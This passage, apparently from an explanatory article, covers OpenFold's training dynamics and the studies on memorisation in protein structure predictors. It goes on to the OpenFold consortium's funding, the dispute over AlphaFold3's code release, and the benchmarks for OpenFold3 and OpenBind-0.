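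DSSP requires more precise atom positions than GDT-TS does. GDT-TS gives credit to atoms that are a few ångströms out of place. DSSP identifies helices and sheets from the hydrogen bonds along the chain, and a small error in an atom's position can make it miss such a bond. A stretch of chain can therefore coil in roughly the right way, and score well as a fragment, before DSSP counts it as a helix. OpenFold probably learns rough local shape first, then rough global shape, then exact local geometry. Ahdritz and colleagues accept that it may learn aspects of secondary structure before DSSP can detect them.

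Helices seemed to appear all at once during training. For each true helix, the team measured the longest unbroken part that the model had recovered, and at almost every stage this was either none of the helix or all of it. The same caution applies here, because the atoms may have been gradually approaching positions at which DSSP accepts the whole helix. The model learned short helices and narrow sheets before long helices and wide sheets, but by the end size made almost no difference.

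Predictions also gained dimensions during training. At first, the structure module did not properly spread the residues out from their common starting point. The team used principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a structure extends furthest, then the next furthest at right angles to it, and then the third. Predictions first looked roughly like the later structure squashed onto a line, then onto a plane, and then filled out in three dimensions. The stages overlapped, but the growth was closer to one dimension at a time than all three together. According to the review *Deep learning for protein structure prediction and design* (2024), independent training runs tended to go through a similar progression.

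Quite early in training, when most predictions were still poor, the model's confidence score (pLDDT) was already higher for the better ones. But the scores were too high at first, soon became too low, and only gradually came to match the model's actual accuracy.

Lu, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026), in *Two Stages of Folding*, studied how finished models fold a protein by copying internal values from one protein into another partway through a prediction. They copied values from a β-hairpin (two strands joined by a turn) into a protein with two helices in that place, and also did the reverse. In OpenFold and two other models, copying the sequence values worked only in roughly the first eight of the 48 blocks. In OpenFold, copying the pair representation worked from about block 25. The early blocks pass chemical properties such as electric charge into the pair representation, and the late ones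 turn it into something close to a map of distances. When Lu and colleagues altered the internal values so that two neighbouring helices appeared to carry opposite charges, some of these helix pairs became hairpins, as one would expect if the model uses the attraction between charges. This supports the idea that OpenFold has learned some reusable local chemistry, at least for this simple motif.

### Later evidence on memorisation

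Several studies from 2025 and 2026 conclude that structure predictors rely heavily on memorised examples, which appears to conflict with OpenFold's results on unseen folds. The largest, *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026), tests a different task, co-folding, in which a model predicts a protein together with the molecules it binds. Its benchmark, Runs N' Poses, contains 2,600 complexes of proteins with small molecules (ligands), all released after the models' training cut-off of 30 September 2021. For each complex, the researchers measured how closely any training example matched it in both the binding pocket and the ligand's position within it.

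AlphaFold3 and three similar models (Chai-1, Protenix and Boltz-1) did much better on complexes that resembled their training data. A conventional physics-based docking program did about equally well on familiar and unfamiliar complexes when given the correct protein structure, so the unfamiliar ones were not inherently harder. Boltz-2 was no better than Boltz-1 on unfamiliar complexes, even though it trained on over 25,000 additional PDB entries.

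The models mostly predicted the proteins themselves correctly, scoring above 0.8 on the local accuracy of the binding pocket in 90 to 92% of cases. Failures usually involved an unfamiliar ligand position in an otherwise familiar pocket. Škrinjar and colleagues write that AlphaFold2 did generalise to proteins without related structures in the PDB, thanks to coevolution, and that co-folding models have no comparable source of information about ligands. Their benchmark therefore supports the warning from Ahdritz and colleagues about problems without a coevolutionary signal, but doesn't test OpenFold's claim about unseen protein folds. Developers of newer models, including OpenFold3, have since used the benchmark to look for the same weakness.

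Other work on binding mostly agrees. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (2025) reports that models tended to keep a ligand in its original position even after researchers altered the binding site so that the ligand should no longer fit. Antibodies and their targets should not show coevolution either, and *Evaluating deep learning based structure prediction methods on antibody–antigen complexes* (2026) found that AlphaFold3 predicted these pairs better when its training set contained a similar pair.

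*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (2026) reports a counterexample. Three co-folding models placed the centre of the ligand within 2.5 Å of its correct position in 90 to 92% of cases, compared with 80% for a docking program. They also did well on ligands unlike those in training. All the complexes involve one viral enzyme, Mac1, so the result covers new ligands but not new pockets.

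Fold-switching proteins, which can adopt two quite different structures, bear more directly on OpenFold's claim. AlphaFold2 sometimes predicts both structures. *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024) used OpenFold's published list of training chains to find out which structures AlphaFold2 had probably seen in training, because DeepMind had not released its own list. *Memorization bias impacts modeling of alternative conformational states* (2025) cites a success rate of only 35% for second structures, across more than 280,000 predictions. The review *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) reports that, for proteins outside the training set, the prediction methods succeeded in one case out of seven.

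Schafer and Porter (2025), in *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, tested memorisation more directly. They ran eight fold-switching proteins through CFold, a version of AlphaFold2 that other researchers had retrained on a reduced set of structures. CFold's training data contained only one of the two structures for seven of these proteins. In 1,300 to 4,300 predictions per protein, CFold produced only one of the seven missing structures accurately and with high confidence. The original AlphaFold2 predicts both structures correctly for seven of the eight proteins, so its success probably depends on having been trained on them.

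CFold's smaller training set might be the cause instead. Schafer and Porter think this unlikely, partly because OpenFold did nearly as well with 10,000 structures as with the full set, and CFold had more than 50,000. But the OpenFold result is an average over ordinary proteins early in training, so it is weak evidence about rare second structures.

These findings and OpenFold's can both be right. In the hold-out experiments, the model had to find the main structure of an unfamiliar protein, which the MSA usually indicates. A fold switcher's second structure often leaves a weaker trace in the MSA. CFold did better where the two structures were more alike, and the fold-switching review gives it a 57% success rate on alternative structures in general. The review also reports cases that are harder to reconcile with OpenFold's findings, in which AlphaFold2 predicted a structure that contradicted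 strong coevolution in its own input. AlphaFold2 therefore sometimes predicts a memorised structure even when the MSA is informative.

Schafer and Porter suggest that the strongest test would be to retrain AlphaFold2 on everything except the second structures of these proteins, which would take a lot of computing. OpenFold's training code makes that possible outside DeepMind. A run of 1,500 GPU-hours could give a first answer, but a failure would be hard to interpret because a model at that stage has not yet learned the rarer kinds of structure.

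## Who uses OpenFold, how it was received and what followed

Other programmers have reused parts of OpenFold's code, as the team had hoped. According to Understanding AI, Meta used parts of OpenFold's architecture in ESMFold, which predicts a protein's structure from its sequence alone, without an MSA. SandboxAQ, a California company, built AQAffinity on OpenFold to predict how strongly a molecule binds to a protein. ChimeraX, a program for viewing structures, includes code from OpenFold3, the team's later co-folding model. Goddard writes in *Update OpenFold to preview 2* that ChimeraX's developers took that code from an early version and plan to update it.

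Other researchers have studied the model itself. Hayes and Krishnan switched off its components, and Lu and colleagues altered its internal values. A PyTorch version is probably easier for most researchers to alter than DeepMind's own code, which they could also have used. People have drawn opposite lessons from this kind of work. AlQuraishi told the biotechnology magazine GEN that OpenFold had shown AlphaFold2 to be quite robust on unfamiliar structures, but Stephanie Wankowicz, a structural biologist, told a reporter that the model memorises structures it has seen. She still thinks that rebuilding AlphaFold2 gave useful insight into how it works.

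The largest documented use of OpenFold is by its own team, which needed predicted structures for 13 million proteins to train OpenFold3, as DeepMind had for AlphaFold3. According to the OpenFold3 Team's *OpenFold3-preview2 Technical Report*, the team took sequences from MGnify, a public database of proteins from microbial communities, and computed MSAs for about 5 million of them with the slow, sensitive search programs. It used the faster MMseqs2 for another 10 million and dropped the 2 million of these with too few distinct relatives. It then ran OpenFold twice on each protein, once with templates and once without, and kept the structure with the higher confidence.

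That makes 26 million predictions, enough for OpenFold's speed to matter. At about a minute each, they would take AlphaFold2's network about 430,000 GPU-hours, and a program three times as fast would save almost 290,000 of those hours. The team used DeepMind's weights for these predictions, so OpenFold3, like the first OpenFold, learned partly from AlphaFold2.

### What drug companies pay for

The team announced OpenFold's release in June 2022 and said the same day that drug companies would help fund further work. The companies do so through the OpenFold Consortium, which AlQuraishi's laboratory founded in February 2022 with four companies: Arzeda, Cyrus Biotechnology, Outpace Bio and Genentech's Prescient Design. The non-profit Open Molecular Software Foundation hosts the consortium. By April 2025 it had 24 member companies, six of them global drug firms, according to American Pharmaceutical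 Review's *Non-Profit AI Consortium Adds Pharma Companies*. Eleven more members, including Daiichi Sankyo and Flagship Pioneering, joined in June 2026.

Member companies pay for a vote on research priorities and early access to the models for internal use. In SandboxAQ's *OpenFold AI Research Consortium Welcomes Six New Members*, one member, Congruence Therapeutics, also cited early access to datasets as a reason for joining. Everyone else gets the models later, along with the source code and training data, under licences that allow commercial use. Understanding AI suggests that the companies would probably prefer exclusive access, but that they also badly want to avoid depending on Google.

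Mallory Tollefson, the consortium's business development manager, told Understanding AI that the project had probably used about $17 million of donated computing. AlQuraishi estimates that the dataset for OpenFold3 accounts for about $15 million. Understanding AI divides the $17 million among 37 members, or about $460,000 each, and judges this cheaper than licensing a commercial model. The real cost to a member could be quite different, because the $17 million excludes salaries and the OpenFold3 Team's list of computing donors includes a US government laboratory and a British university as well as companies.

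Besides money, the academics gain access to companies' computers. Jennifer Wei, an OpenFold engineer who previously worked at Google, said that these suit long training runs better than the computers at national laboratories, which limit a job to a day or a week. In 2018, AlQuraishi had found that universities lacked professional software engineers, a role Wei fills at OpenFold. Drug companies can also test the models on private data and tell the team how well the models work, although the companies rarely publish the results.

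Drug companies are much less willing to share their data. Only about 2% of the public structures used to train AlphaFold3 and OpenFold3 show a protein with a drug-like molecule, according to Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions*. That is roughly 4,000 of the PDB's 200,000 or so structures. Drug companies hold thousands more in their own archives. Five of them have agreed to use theirs through federated training, which keeps the data with their owners. Each company trains a copy of OpenFold3 on 4,000 to 8,000 of its own structures. Apheris, a firm in Berlin, combines the trained copies into one model and sends it back for another round. Only the companies that contribute data will receive the result. OpenFold3's licence allows this, so some of the most useful improvements to the model may stay private.

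### The dispute over AlphaFold3

DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, a sister company that develops drugs, published AlphaFold3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024, six days before OpenFold's own paper appeared in *Nature Methods*. AlphaFold3 predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules, including drugs. The paper came with pseudocode but not the code or the weights. Outsiders could use the model only through a website, for non-commercial purposes, and were at first limited to ten predictions a day. The site accepted only a fixed list of small molecules, so researchers could not use it to predict how a new drug candidate would bind, although such predictions were among the paper's central claims.

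Roland Dunbrack of the Fox Chase Cancer Center in Philadelphia had reviewed the paper and repeatedly asked for the code without success. He joined nine other scientists in an open letter that gathered more than 1,000 signatures by the end of May. In *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues argued that turning the pseudocode into working code would take months, and that restricted access would make it hard to check the result against the original. They accepted that companies may profit from their inventions, but thought that so little disclosure was appropriate for an announcement on a company website, not for a scientific paper.

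AlQuraishi had been pleased with how DeepMind handled AlphaFold2, but this time he objected, mainly to the journal's conduct. He told GEN that *Nature* seemed to apply a double standard, because it expects source code from academics but had excused an industrial laboratory. He feared that this might lower standards of openness across the field. *Nature*'s editors replied in an editorial that most of the world's research is privately funded and never reaches a peer-reviewed journal, so journals should work with companies to get more of it reviewed. That is a reasonable aim but a weak defence of a review in which Dunbrack could not examine the code.

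AlQuraishi also had a practical argument for releasing weights. After AlphaFold2 came out, many researchers analysed where it succeeded and failed, and he considered this work "incredibly valuable" for finding out what such systems learn and how. Nobody could do the same for AlphaFold3 until DeepMind released the weights or someone reproduced the model. He said his group had already begun a reproduction, which would also let people train new versions, possibly on private data.

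DeepMind explained the restrictions by saying that a web server balanced researchers' access against its own commercial interests, according to *AI protein prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now more open*, a *Nature* news report reposted by Human Progress. Isomorphic Labs was already using the model to look for drugs.

In a statement printed in Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), *Nature*'s editor-in-chief, Magdalena Skipper, named biosecurity as one of many factors the journal considers when deciding whether authors must release code. She did not say that it had been decisive for AlphaFold3. GEN reported that John Jumper, a senior author of the paper, told the press that the two companies had consulted more than 50 experts in biosecurity, bioethics and AI safety, and had concluded that the benefits to science far outweighed the added risk. DeepMind was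 offering only a restricted website at the time, so his remark doesn't establish that downloadable weights would be equally safe. But the company soon promised to give academics the weights, which suggests that biosecurity was not its main reason for withholding them. AlQuraishi's comments to GEN were about scientific standards and access for research, not biosecurity.

By 2026, researchers had shown that AI tools can change a dangerous protein's sequence enough to evade the screening software of DNA synthesis companies while keeping its structure similar. Rosetta Commons' *Debating the balance between model openness and biosecurity guardrails* describes proposals to restrict sensitive models and data to vetted researchers, and the worry that this could harm scientists in poorer settings who rely on open software. Users can often get around safeguards built into a model, but making and testing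 a dangerous protein in the laboratory remains difficult.

DeepMind raised the website's limit to 20 predictions a day and released AlphaFold3's code and weights in November 2024. Anyone may download the code for non-commercial use, but only academics can get the weights, on request and at DeepMind's discretion. Academics can now study AlphaFold3's failures, as AlQuraishi wanted, but the terms forbid them to train the model further or to train another model on its outputs. Drug companies cannot use it at all.

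### OpenFold3 and its rivals

Other groups reproduced AlphaFold3 before AlQuraishi's did. The company Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September 2024, and a laboratory at MIT followed with Boltz-1 in November. AlQuraishi's group and its partners released a preview of OpenFold3 on 28 October 2025, almost 18 months after the AlphaFold3 paper. There was no OpenFold 2, because the team matched its numbering to DeepMind's. By the time of the preview, many scientists who needed an open model had settled on others. Speaking to Understanding AI, several people praised Boltz-2, which was released in June 2025.

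Part of the delay came from computing the full training set that the team wanted to publish. The model was also harder to train. AlQuraishi said that the first OpenFold had largely worked on its first full run, while OpenFold3 needed more "nursing" because it has to handle several kinds of molecule, and improving it on one can make it worse on another. Woody Sherman, who chairs the consortium's executive committee, told Science News that some of DeepMind's technical settings appear in neither the code nor the paper's supplement.

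Several members announced plans for OpenFold3 when the preview was released. Novo Nordisk intended to adapt the model to its own data for drug discovery, and Bayer planned to use it to study proteins from crops, weeds and pests. Sherman called the model "a starting point" and did not expect dramatic changes in drug discovery yet.

The team released a second preview, with new weights, in March 2026. It trained this version for 155,000 steps on 256 Nvidia H100 GPUs, compared with 44 older GPUs for the first OpenFold. This time it also published the training data, which anyone may use with attribution. The OpenFold3 Team describes the second preview as the only reproduction of AlphaFold3 that others can train from scratch and that comes close to the original's accuracy.

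The second preview also corrected three bugs in the first:

- When the model uses templates, it needs to know whether two residues belong to the same chain. The code multiplied the numbers of the two chains when it should have checked whether they were equal, so residues in chains 2 and 3 would get a value of 6 when the right answer was 0.
- The code did not filter out templates in which experimenters had failed to locate many of the relevant residues.
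- In computing the targets for the confidence score, the code applied the 15 Å limit wrongly. The set of atom pairs it checked varied with the quality of the prediction, so good and bad predictions faced different tests.

The team found a new error after training. It had used the first preview to predict about 125,000 RNA structures as extra training data, and a software library for AMD processors had made some of them less chemically valid. The published dataset contains corrected structures, so it differs slightly from the data used to train the released weights, and retraining the model on it will probably not give exactly the same result.

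The team compared the second preview with competing models on several public benchmarks. For proteins with small molecules, it used Runs N' Poses, which Škrinjar and colleagues built to test for memorisation. AlphaFold3 was still the best model overall, and OpenFold3 was about level with Protenix-v1, a reproduction by the Chinese company ByteDance. OpenFold3 makes 25 predictions for each complex and picks one using its own confidence scores. It trailed AlphaFold3 by less when the team scored the best of the 25 instead of the one the model picked. The model therefore often produces a good structure but ranks a worse one above it, so better ranking alone would close part of the gap.

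OpenFold3 and Boltz-2 performed about equally well on complexes released after Boltz-2's training cut-off, although Boltz-2 had trained on more recent data. Boltz-2 was slightly better on complexes similar to its training data, and OpenFold3 seemed to do better on the least similar ones.

On FoldBench, which covers proteins, DNA, RNA and their complexes, OpenFold3 did about as well as AlphaFold3 and Protenix-v1. It scored slightly lower on DNA alone, RNA alone, pairs of proteins and proteins bound to DNA, but matched or beat them on single proteins and proteins bound to RNA. Most of these differences were within statistical variation.

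Antibodies were harder. AlphaFold3 predicts antibodies bound to their targets more accurately when it makes many more attempts, and the team gave OpenFold3 and Protenix-v1 the same 1,000 random starting points. Both improved, but less than AlphaFold3 did. The consortium has made antibodies a priority for 2026.

The OpenFold3 Team ran these comparisons itself, though it published its benchmarking code and took many of the other models' scores from those models' releases or from the benchmarks' creators. It found that OpenFold3 generally beats the other reproductions except Protenix-v1. The letter's signatories were right that rebuilding the model from pseudocode would take months. Nearly two years later, the team acknowledged that no reproduction had matched AlphaFold3 on every kind of molecule.

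In May 2026, after those tests, Biohub (2026), a research organisation in California, released ESMFold2, an open model that also predicts complexes and builds on a language model trained on about 2.8 billion protein sequences. The OpenFold team followed its second preview with version 0.4.1, which added support for AMD processors. In August 2026 the documentation still listed the model as a preview. According to OpenFold's package notes, the team is still developing the final version and working towards full parity with AlphaFold3.

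### OpenBind

OpenBind, a British project, has since built a new model on OpenFold3. The University of Oxford and Diamond Light Source, a research facility that produces intense X-rays, founded it to measure how thousands of drug-like molecules bind to proteins and to publish the results. The British government gave it £8 million. AlQuraishi belongs to the team. In Diamond Light Source's *OpenBind's first data and model release marks a milestone*, he points out that AlphaFold2 depended on decades of structures in the PDB and that no equivalent exists for proteins bound to drugs. The first dataset, released in May 2026, has structures of 699 compounds bound to a protein from the virus EV-A71, with binding strengths for 601 of them, according to the University of Oxford's *OpenBind releases first open dataset and AI model for drug discovery* (2026).

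OpenBind-0, a general model that followed that summer, has an architecture based on OpenFold3 and was trained on PDB structures up to June 2025. Its developers concentrated on small molecules and added a correction called chemical steering. Models of this kind start with atoms in random positions and move them into place over many steps, during which steering nudges them towards chemically possible shapes. This raised the share of predictions that were both accurate and physically valid from 48% to 61%, according to *New OpenBind-0 model and dataset benchmark co-folding tools in drug discovery* (Colbert, 2026).

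The results varied enormously between proteins. These are the shares of cases in which at least one of 25 predictions was right:

| Protein | OpenBind-0 | OpenFold3, second preview | Protenix-v1 (2025 data) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EV-A71 2A protease | 92.2% | – | – |
| FatA thioesterase | 28.2% | 14.5% | 39.4% |

On FatA, OpenBind-0 did about twice as well as the OpenFold3 preview but was still well behind Protenix-v1. On the enzymes that dengue and Zika viruses use to copy their genomes, co-folding models succeeded less than 10% of the time. They often put the molecule in the wrong pocket or got the pocket's shape wrong, because these enzymes are flexible and unlike most of the training data.

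The OpenBind team also tried training models further on structures of the target protein. This helped in only some cases, so drug companies that plan to adapt OpenFold3 to their own targets in the same way can't be sure it will help.
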